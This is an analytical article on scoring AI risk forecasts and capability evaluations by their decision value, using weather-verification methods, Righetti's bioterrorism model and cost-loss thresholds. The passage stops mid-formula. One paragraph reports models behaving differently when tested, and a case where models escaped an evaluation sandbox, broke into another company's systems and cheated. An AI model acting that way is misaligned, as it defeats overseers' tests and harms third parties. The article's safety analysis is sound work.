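# Judging AI risk forecasts and capability evaluations by their decision value

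## What makes a forecast or a capability test useful

People who make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on two sources of information about its dangers. Forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how likely serious harm is to follow. Evaluators test an existing system, often before its developer releases it, to see whether it could help someone do serious harm. Both kinds of work cost money and can delay a product. The people who pay for them have decisions to make, such as whether to release a model or how much to spend on guarding it. The decision value of a forecast or a test is how much it improves the outcomes of such decisions, on average.

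A forecast can be accurate and still have no decision value. Meteorologists have worked on this problem longer than anyone else. British forecasters were issuing storm warnings in the early 1860s, but checking forecasts against outcomes, which meteorologists call verification, got little attention before 1880, according to a history by the American meteorologist Allan Murphy. Accounts of verification usually start with Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884. Most of the vocabulary for judging AI forecasts and tests comes from this work.

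### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Forecasters and the people who use their forecasts often disagree about which forecasts were good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, attributed much of this disagreement to people using "good" to mean three different things.

A forecast is consistent when it matches what the forecaster really thinks. A forecaster is inconsistent if they believe the chance of rain is 30% but announce 60% because people don't complain about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. An evaluator is also inconsistent if they privately put the chance that a model is dangerous at one in five but write "unlikely" because the launch is next week. Outsiders can rarely detect this. Brooks and Doswell (1996), for example, could not assess consistency when they verified a set of weather forecasts.

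A forecast's quality is how closely it matches what happened. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, lists nine attributes of quality that Murphy described, including bias, accuracy, and skill (how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline such as the long-run average).

A forecast's value is the benefit, in money or otherwise, that people get from using it to make decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's statement that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value."

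A forecast can be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. The Joint Working Group gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps nobody. The group also describes a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong place. The model would score poorly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster deciding whether to warn the public might find it very useful. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks even imagine a weather service that is always wrong, from which a sensible user would benefit greatly by doing the opposite of whatever it advised.

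Severe thunderstorm warnings generally come less than an hour before the storm, and a farmer can do very little to protect a crop from hail in that time. The farmer can buy insurance, but that decision depends on how often hail falls in the district, so better hailstorm forecasts would hardly change it. Plenty of AI forecasts could have similarly little effect on decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes high-precision answers to questions that decision-makers never asked.

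Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic, so value can fall as quality rises unless the assessment accounts for the many aspects of quality. Doswell and Brooks give an example. Suppose a weather service measures its quality by the share of real storms it warned of. It can raise that share simply by warning more often, but a user who loses a day's work at every false alarm is then worse off. Users differ in what a precaution costs them and what it saves (the cost-loss model quantifies both), so no single measure of accuracy can suit them all.

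### Forecasts about AI

Some AI forecasts extrapolate a trend in what systems can do. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a human professional needs for software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. Time horizons have risen exponentially with release date, and many people have drawn conclusions about investment and safety from this trend.

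Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic plot. Someone planning to tighten security at the next tenfold increase would want to know which range it covered.

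Other forecasts give dates, such as the year in which AI will be able to do a given job. These are more useful when they state a deadline and a probability, such as "by the end of 2029, with probability 60%", because AI will either meet the deadline or miss it, and an official can attach an action to the forecast. A vaguer forecast, such as "around 2029", is hard to score.

The third sort are probabilities of harm. Righetti (2025) works one out in full in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and estimates six parameters: how many people there are of each relevant type, what share could make the virus, what share would fail or be stopped on the operational side, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would take off, and how many people would die. He then supposes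 that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise influenza and helps them produce a workable attack plan. This raises his yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

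The ranges matter as much as the medians. Righetti's 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and a government might reasonably respond very differently to a risk of 0.15% than to one of 13%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) applies forecasting to the same family of risks and to the effect of safeguards on them.

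### Dangerous-capability evaluations

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the same model can be a serious concern when used by a trained virologist with a laboratory but a minor one when used by a novice without a laboratory.

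Evaluators look for such capabilities in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find hidden text. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their scores are easy to compare across models, but a score alone doesn't show what people could do with the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge how good that help is. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift.

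Two uplift trials described by CSIS show that a model's apparent effect can depend heavily on what the experimenters measure. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would have succeeded with the model.) In the other, 153 participants did practical laboratory work, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. Officials who saw only one of these studies could reach opposite conclusions about whether to restrict a model, depending on which one they saw.

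In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose designing an evaluation around the decision it will inform. The evaluator first finds out who will use the result and for what, then identifies the threats, then the abilities that matter for those threats, and only then sets a level at which an ability becomes dangerous. In their running example, a decision-maker fears that software developers inside critical infrastructure will use AI to attack it. Such insiders already know the network, so it is of little use to test whether the model can scout a target from outside, but it is worth testing whether the model can move from machine to machine inside the network. If the worry were foreign hackers, the list of abilities to test would be different.

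Gekker and colleagues also consider both missed dangers and false alarms. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, people may release a model they should have held back. If the test is too strict, developers face needless restrictions and may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger appears. Misses are currently harder to rule out than false alarms. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers haven't found the right way to prompt it.

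### How company policies tie results to safeguards

Most large AI developers have written down what they will do with capability test results. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of them include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections.

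In rough outline, the company first describes how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and defines the ability the model would need to do so. It tests its models at set times. If a model comes close to having that ability, the company strengthens the protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained system) against theft and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards aren't ready, nine of the policies have conditions for holding back deployment and eight have conditions for halting development.

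Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. OpenAI had two levels. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. xAI and Magic relied on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft preferred qualitative descriptions because they are more flexible. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

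The Anthropic and OpenAI definitions describe an ability, but they don't specify how sure the company has to be that a model has the ability before it acts, or what it should do at a probability of 10% or 40%. That requires a different kind of threshold, an action threshold, based on the consequences of being wrong.

### Counting warnings and outcomes

The simplest way to judge yes-or-no warnings is to sort every case into a two-by-two table. In an invented example, evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 20 are actually dangerous, and issue warnings as follows.

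| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 (hits) | 98 (false alarms) | 114 |
| No warning | 4 (misses) | 882 (correct negatives) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of dangerous cases that the evaluators warned about, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that they warned about, here 98 of 980, or 10%.

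People often confuse that last figure with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, which in this example is 98 of 114, or 86%. Both numbers are correct, but a developer who hears "10% false alarms" will treat the next warning quite differently from one who hears "86% of alarms are false", so it is worth checking which one a report gives.

An evaluator who skipped the testing and declared every model safe would be right about 980 of 1,000 models, an accuracy of 98%. The evaluators who did the testing were right about only 898, or 89.8%. Yet the evaluator who tested nothing has a hit rate of zero, and giving every model the same verdict can't help anyone tell dangerous models from safe ones. Accuracy misleads like this whenever the event is rare. When the event is more common, always predicting that it won't happen is less accurate. In the Joint Working Group's made-up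 year of rain forecasts, it rained on 105 of 365 days, and the forecaster was right 83% of the time, while always saying "dry" would have been right only 71% of the time.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate have to be judged together, because anyone can get a perfect hit rate by always warning or a perfect false alarm rate by never warning. Whether catching 16 dangers justifies delaying 98 harmless models depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a missed danger, which the table doesn't show.

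Probability forecasts need other measures. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

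Calibration and the Brier score can also make a useless forecast look good. A forecaster who gives each of the 1,000 models a 2% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0196, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Using the test does a little better. About 14% of the models with a warning are dangerous, compared with about 0.5% of the rest, and a forecaster who used those two probabilities would score 0.0177. So a test that picks out four-fifths of the dangerous models improves the Brier score by about a tenth, and a reader who looked only at the score could easily conclude that the test was hardly worth running.

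### Where the comparison with weather is weak

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against a new outcome every day, but developers release far fewer frontier models. If 2% of them were dangerous, we would expect only one dangerous model among fifty, and a hit rate computed from one case can only be 0% or 100%. The Joint Working Group advises putting error bounds on any score, especially for rare events. For dangerous models, the error bounds on the hit rate would often cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

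There is no record of the worst harms. If Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year is right, the epidemic he describes would happen about once in 670 years, too rarely for anyone to check the estimate by waiting. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. It proposes supplementing accuracy with other measures, such as how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. This last measure may identify thoughtful forecasters, but it can't rule out that the whole group is wrong.

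Judging a forecast or a test also requires deciding what counts as the event. A rain gauge shows fairly clearly whether it rained, but dangerous biological ability is harder to define. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expects it to emerge along a spectrum of assistance, with no single clear line. Somebody has to decide which models belong in the "Dangerous" column of the table above, probably using another imperfect test. Meteorologists usually ignore errors in their observations because they are small compared with the errors in the forecasts, but nobody can assume that errors in classifying AI models are similarly small.

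Finally, AI models and their developers can react to tests and forecasts, unlike the weather. Models may behave differently when tested, and some have interfered with the tests. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run no longer measures what its designers intended, though the break-in was itself fairly strong evidence of hacking ability. If a developer adds safeguards in response to a warning and nothing bad happens, a careless record-keeper will count the warning as a false alarm.

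### How far anyone has applied the method to AI

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to score AI risk forecasts or dangerous-capability tests by the costs and losses of the people who use them, though several pieces of work come close in different ways.

Nguyen and Fithian used most of the meteorologists' methods. They had each statistical model predict whether an AI would succeed at tasks left out when fitting the model, then compared the predictions by Brier score and by Murphy diagram, which plots the average loss at every possible threshold. Their two new models beat the baseline on all twelve measures. However, the predictions covered only success on software tasks and were not tied to any precaution or harm.

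*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a mathematical model of testing around something like a hit rate and explicitly leaves out the harms. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how late evaluators on a tight budget would notice that an AI had crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators using a conventional weighted score often noticed late or never, while the lag did not appear with METR's method of estimating time horizons. The simulation does not include the consequences of late detection.

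Epidemiologists have begun scoring forecasts by their value to decision-makers, a step still missing for AI. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) adapts the meteorologists' approach to epidemics. It compares the total a decision-maker would expect to spend and lose when acting on a forecast with the total when acting on historical frequencies alone. A negative score means the decision-maker would have done better with the historical frequencies. Doing the same for AI requires a loss, a probability and the cost of a precaution. Righetti supplies the first two for one scenario, putting the additional expected damage at roughly $100 billion a year, but leaves others to compare that with the cost of the safeguards.

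## Write down the decision and find the probability at which to act

### The cost-loss rule

An action threshold depends on what a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent. Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for $2,000, and a frost would destroy $20,000 of blossom in an unheated orchard. The grower's costs are as follows.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the orchard | $2,000 | $2,000 |
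| Do nothing | $20,000 | $0 |

Heating costs $2,000 whether or not the frost comes. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs p × $20,000 on average. These costs are equal when p is 10%, so the grower should heat the orchard only if p is higher than that.

In general, acting costs C and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, which meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio. A neighbour with more valuable trees has a larger L, and so should start heating at a lower probability even with the same forecast. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, recalls using this model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the late 1990s to explain probability forecasts to people who had to make yes-or-no decisions.

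L is the loss that the precaution prevents, which may be much less than the damage from the event. If the event does damage D and the precaution prevents a share e of it, acting costs C + p(1 − e)D on average and not acting costs pD. Acting is cheaper when p is greater than C/(eD), so L is eD. If the grower's heaters save only half the blossom, L is $10,000 and the threshold doubles to 20%. If a precaution costs more than it could save, C/L is above 1 and the precaution isn't worth taking, whatever the forecast.

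A low threshold brings many false alarms. When the chance of frost is exactly 10%, the grower heats the orchard unnecessarily on nine nights for every night of frost. Heating on those ten nights costs $20,000, the same as the loss from one frost without heating, so the nine false alarms alone don't show that the grower was too cautious. But the rule assumes that the grower cares only about average costs. If one bad frost would bankrupt the business, it makes sense to start heating at a lower probability.

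### What to write down before an AI release

A company deciding whether to add safeguards to a new model can draw up the same table, with "has the dangerous capability" and "doesn't have it" in place of frost and no frost. The arithmetic is just as easy, but filling in the entries takes much more work.

The table needs a named decision-maker, because a company and a government have different costs and losses. It also needs a list of actions that the decision-maker can take. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds are only meaningful if they connect to decisions such as halting development, restricting deployment or spending more on safeguards. The list should separate different kinds of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between publishing a model's weights (which the company can't take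 back), offering the model to the public through the company's servers, and offering it only to trusted users. It multiplies the expected harm by a different factor for each, with public access through the company's servers set at 1.

The decision depends on whether the model has the dangerous capability, which should be defined precisely enough to test. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose checking whether a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, using at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The definition should include the token budget because models get further with more tokens, so a model that fails at 100 million might succeed at a billion.

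The cost C includes everything the decision-maker gives up by acting. For safeguards, this could be engineers' time, sales lost during a delay, and research that biologists can't do because the model refuses their legitimate questions.

The loss L is the harm with no safeguards minus the harm with them, so it depends on what else the estimator assumes about the world. Developers often report a model's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use inconsistent baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models, its competitors' models or neither. If the baseline includes harm that competitors are about to cause anyway, every company can conclude that its own model adds little.

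Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The period the estimate covers matters too. A 12-month estimate fits a company's planning cycle but would leave out harm from a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop.

### Righetti's estimate of the loss

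Righetti's model of bioterrorism is one of the few public attempts to estimate a loss from a test result. He starts with a capability that an experiment could confirm. In a randomised trial, 100 people with science or engineering degrees would spend three months trying to make a virus about as complex as influenza. The AI counts as a dangerous "lab coach" if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points over that of people with only the internet and 2023-era AI. It must also be an "ops coach", meaning that a panel of judges gives the attack plans people write with its help an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

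Righetti abbreviates the six quantities in his model as ALORED. The first four vary with education. A counts only people with enough money to make an attempt. L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, not the L in the cost-loss ratio. Where the AI changes a value, the table gives the values before and after.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
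| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed operationally (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The AI doesn't change E, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, which is 20%, or D, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, which is 2.5 million. Multiplying the central values of the first five quantities gives a yearly probability of an epidemic of about 0.16% before the AI arrives and 1.1% after. These are close to the 0.15% and 1.0% from Righetti's simulation, which lets every quantity vary. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before the AI arrives. Afterwards, the science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of it, largely because there are so many of them.

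The laboratory success rates depend partly on how long people persevere. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. He checked this estimate against data on dieting and gym membership. Of those willing to spend one month, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. An AI that helped only the most persistent would therefore add fairly little to the risk.

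Some of the quantities reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who would try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Adding the two separate effects would therefore badly underestimate the loss.

Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values each life at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so the extra 12,000 deaths represent a loss of $105 billion. He accepts that lower values are defensible for the world as a whole. At $3 million per life, one of the alternatives he lists, the loss would be $36 billion. These figures leave out economic damage, which he estimates at a further $0.57 million per death. He also estimates that if AI helped to identify viruses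 capable of causing a pandemic as well, there would be 50,000 extra deaths a year, a loss of about $440 billion at $8.75 million per life.

The 90% interval for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on the number of capable people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many people would try and whether the available viruses would spread. His eleven reviewers gave medians of 2,000 deaths before and 8,000 after, so their estimate of the increase was half of his. The six subject experts among them went only from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' intervals for the same quantity didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their numbers, so the rough agreement between their medians and his is weaker support than it looks.

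Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the answer downwards, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to estimate each step for an average person, but anyone who reaches the later steps is unusually able. For instance, the 1% of graduates who could make the virus are probably better than most at avoiding the police. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate as well as one for each step.

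### Estimating step by step or asking directly

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general version of this approach. The analyst chooses representative scenarios and breaks each one into the number of attackers, how often they try, the probability that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. The analyst estimates these quantities for attackers without AI, picks relevant test scores, and asks experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. A simulation then combines the answers. The aim is to reach conclusions such as that a model which scores above some level is 90% likely to cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year.

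A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues argue that company policies based on capability thresholds never measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. L can't be estimated without that figure. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, held a discussion, and then estimated it again. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The language models often gave lower figures than the human experts for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so their work can't yet provide an L for a particular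 release.

It might be better to show experts the AI model and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. They would know far more about the model than they could learn from two benchmark scores. They could also allow for factors the multiplication leaves out, such as more attackers adopting a method once it proves profitable, or companies spending more on defence as their losses mount. If experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, whoever designed the calculation has in effect overruled some of them.

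Narrow questions are easier to answer, and experts are more likely to interpret them in the same way. Two people asked about "annual damage" may picture quite different attacks. Breaking a broad question into narrower ones can also show which step a safeguard should target.

Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same cyberattacks. Biology offers a rough comparison, because Williams and colleagues surveyed people who hadn't seen Righetti's model and asked them similar questions. According to Righetti, their medians were about 0.3% before and 2% after, twice his own, though they may also have been counting laboratory accidents. A factor of two is small when the 90% interval for the higher figure spans a factor of 85. It seems sensible to collect both kinds of estimate where there is money for it, and to treat a large gap between them as a sign that the step-by-step model is missing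 something.

### A worked threshold

Suppose a company thinks its new model may have the capability that Righetti describes. His central estimate of the extra loss is $100 billion a year. Suppose also, for illustration, that safeguards would prevent half of the harm and that this model would account for only a tenth of it, because attackers could also use other companies' models. L is then $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.1, or $5 billion a year.

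If the safeguards cost $100 million a year, the threshold is 2%. If they cost $1 billion a year, it is 20%.

The company should compare these thresholds with the probability that its model has the capability, not with the 1.0% yearly probability of an epidemic. Righetti has already used that 1.0% to calculate the loss, so using it again would count the rarity of attacks twice and make the safeguards look unnecessary.

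In the earlier invented example of 1,000 tested models, a model had a 14% chance of being dangerous if it triggered a warning and about 0.5% if it didn't. A company with the $100 million safeguards should add them only after a warning. A company whose safeguards cost $1 billion shouldn't add them in either case, so this test couldn't affect its decision.

The assumption that one model accounts for a tenth of the harm may not hold. If competitors offer the same capability without safeguards, attackers can switch to them, and protecting one model may prevent only a hundredth of the harm that protecting all of them would. L then falls to $500 million, and even the cheaper safeguards have a threshold of 20%. But if the industry consists of ten such companies and all of them add safeguards, they spend $1 billion in total and prevent $50 billion of harm, so the threshold is 2%. A regulator could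 therefore correctly conclude that all ten should buy safeguards, even if each company has correctly concluded that its own aren't worth buying.

### When the company and society lose different amounts

Even with a single company, the company pays for the safeguards while others suffer most of the harm. In the worked example, society would lose $5 billion. Suppose the company would lose only $200 million, in damages, fines and lost business. Because the safeguards cost $100 million, the company's threshold for using them is 50%, while society's is 2%. If the model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, the company saves money on average by releasing it without safeguards, but others bear most of the $700 million expected loss that the safeguards would have prevented.

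The losses from a delay can also differ between the company and society. If customers go to a competitor during the delay, the company loses the sales but society may lose very little. If the delay holds up medical research, it harms patients, and the company's accounts don't include that harm.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on such risks. However, companies know the most about their models, and a limit gives them a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require a different assessor for each stage of an attack. Current law includes little of this. Anterola and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for missing a standard shared by all developers. A company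 could comply while using a threshold that reflects only its own losses, so readers of a company's risk assessment should check whose losses it includes.

### When the loss seems unlimited

Some people think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in a standard risk assessment, even a negligible chance of extinction would make the severity appear infinite. C/L is then zero for every precaution, so under the rule a company should take all of them, whatever they cost. In practice the rule would give no guidance, because almost any action might slightly change the chance of extinction. For example, delaying a release could increase that chance if a less careful competitor took the lead.

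One reply is to put a finite figure on the loss. Eight billion lives at $8.75 million each come to $70 quadrillion. Suppose that, if the model has the dangerous capability, a safeguard lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. L is then $70 billion, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion has a threshold of about 1.4%. The threshold stays above zero even when the loss is the death of everyone alive, because L also depends on how much the safeguard lowers the probability of extinction.

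This reply has limits. Economists derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and that value may not apply to the death of everyone. The figure also leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them full weight could multiply L by many thousands. The one in a million is a guess that nobody can check. But we can still use the rule to compare precautions. If two cost the same, the one that lowers the probability of extinction more is better, whatever value we put on extinction.

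### When the estimates are very uncertain

A more general objection is that estimates like Righetti's are too uncertain to calculate with. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply an expected-harm method to biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Righetti himself estimates the loss at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. Under the same assumptions, L could be anywhere from $500 million to $50 billion, and the thresholds vary with it.

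| Yearly loss the safeguards prevent | Threshold if they cost $100 million | Threshold if they cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | Never worth it |
| $5 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $50 billion | 0.2% | 2% |

Some decisions are clear even with a range this wide. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has the capability, it should buy the $100 million safeguards whichever row is right. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, no row justifies buying them. At 14%, the decision depends on which row is right, so a better estimate of the loss would be worth having.

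A company that can't wait for a better estimate should use the average loss, with each possible value weighted by its probability. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average well above the median. If his simulated values follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, his intervals imply averages of roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, four times the difference between the medians, and the thresholds in the worked example would fall from 2% and 20% to about 0.5% and 5%.

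So in this case uncertainty about the loss is a reason to act at a lower probability. How much lower depends on the most extreme epidemics, where the evidence is poorest. Righetti warned his reviewers that log-normal curves can exaggerate these extremes. Regulators often allow for uncertainty by adding a margin of safety, but a company that has already used the average loss risks counting the same extreme cases twice if it adds one too.

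Another option is to set a fixed limit on risk, and Koessler and colleagues give several examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many industries with two such limits require companies whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which is a cost-loss comparison tilted towards safety.

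A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate and then declare that level of risk acceptable. But somebody still has to choose the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probabilities that different industries and countries accept range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. Applying a fixed limit also requires an estimate of the risk, so unreliable estimates remain a problem.

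A fixed limit and the cost-loss rule can recommend different amounts of protection. Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion of extra cyber damage a year, a figure borrowed from the California law, which applies it to a single incident. With inputs they describe as illustrative, a company would have to cut attackers' exposure to its model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of damage a year, or about $670 million for each percentage point of exposure. Cutting exposure further, from 1.5% to 1%, would therefore be worth up to about $330 million a year. The fixed limit doesn't require this further cut, but the cost-loss rule recommends it if it costs less than that. The limit would also require a company to reach 1.5% even if the last part of that reduction cost more than the damage it prevented, which the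 rule would not recommend.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk estimates to help choose their capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. A company could follow this advice by working out, before it tests a model, which test results would put the probability of danger above C/L, and writing down which safeguards it would apply in response. The staff who run the tests could then act on the results straight away. If a later study changed the estimate of the loss tenfold, the company could change the threshold and explain why.

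## Score yes-or-no warnings by the losses they avoid

A decision-maker who knows their cost-loss ratio can work out how much a set of past warnings would have saved them. They add up what they would have spent on precautions and lost to missed events, then compare the total with what it would have been without any warnings. Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts are a good first example because they look worthless by the usual measure of accuracy.

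### Finley's tornado forecasts

Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, he forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996) pools the results in *The Finley Affair*.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
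| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by never forecasting a tornado.

But suppose each district has a rescue service that can put extra crews on standby for $1,000. If a tornado strikes, having those crews ready saves $10,000, so C/L is 10%. Over all 2,803 forecasts, the rescue services would together have paid the following:

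| Policy | Standby | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on standby | $2,803,000 | $0 | $2,803,000 |
| Never on standby | $0 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| Follow Finley | $100,000 | $230,000 | $330,000 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | $51,000 | $0 | $51,000 |

Without forecasts, the cheapest policy is never to go on standby. Compared with that policy, following Finley's forecasts saves $180,000 and following perfect forecasts would save $459,000, so Finley's deliver 39% of the possible saving. This share is their relative economic value, V, for a user with a C/L of 10%.

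### The formula

The same calculation works for any warning system. Let a be the cost-loss ratio, s the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, with all expenses in units of L.

A user who follows the warnings pays a each time there is one. Warnings come in Hs of all cases as hits and in F(1 − s) as false alarms. The user also loses 1 in each missed event, which happens in (1 − H)s of cases. The average expense per case is

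a(Hs + F(1 − s)) + (1 − H)s

Without warnings, always acting costs a and never acting costs s on average, so the best the user can do is the smaller of the two, min(a, s). With a perfect forecast, the user acts only when the event is coming and pays as. V is the saving from the warnings divided by the largest possible saving:

V = [min(a, s) − a(Hs + F(1 − s)) − (1 − H)s] / [min(a, s) − as]

A perfect forecast has a V of 1, and a forecast only as good as the base rate has a V of 0. V is negative if following the warnings leaves the user worse off than ignoring them.

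When a is above s, a user without warnings never acts, and the formula simplifies to

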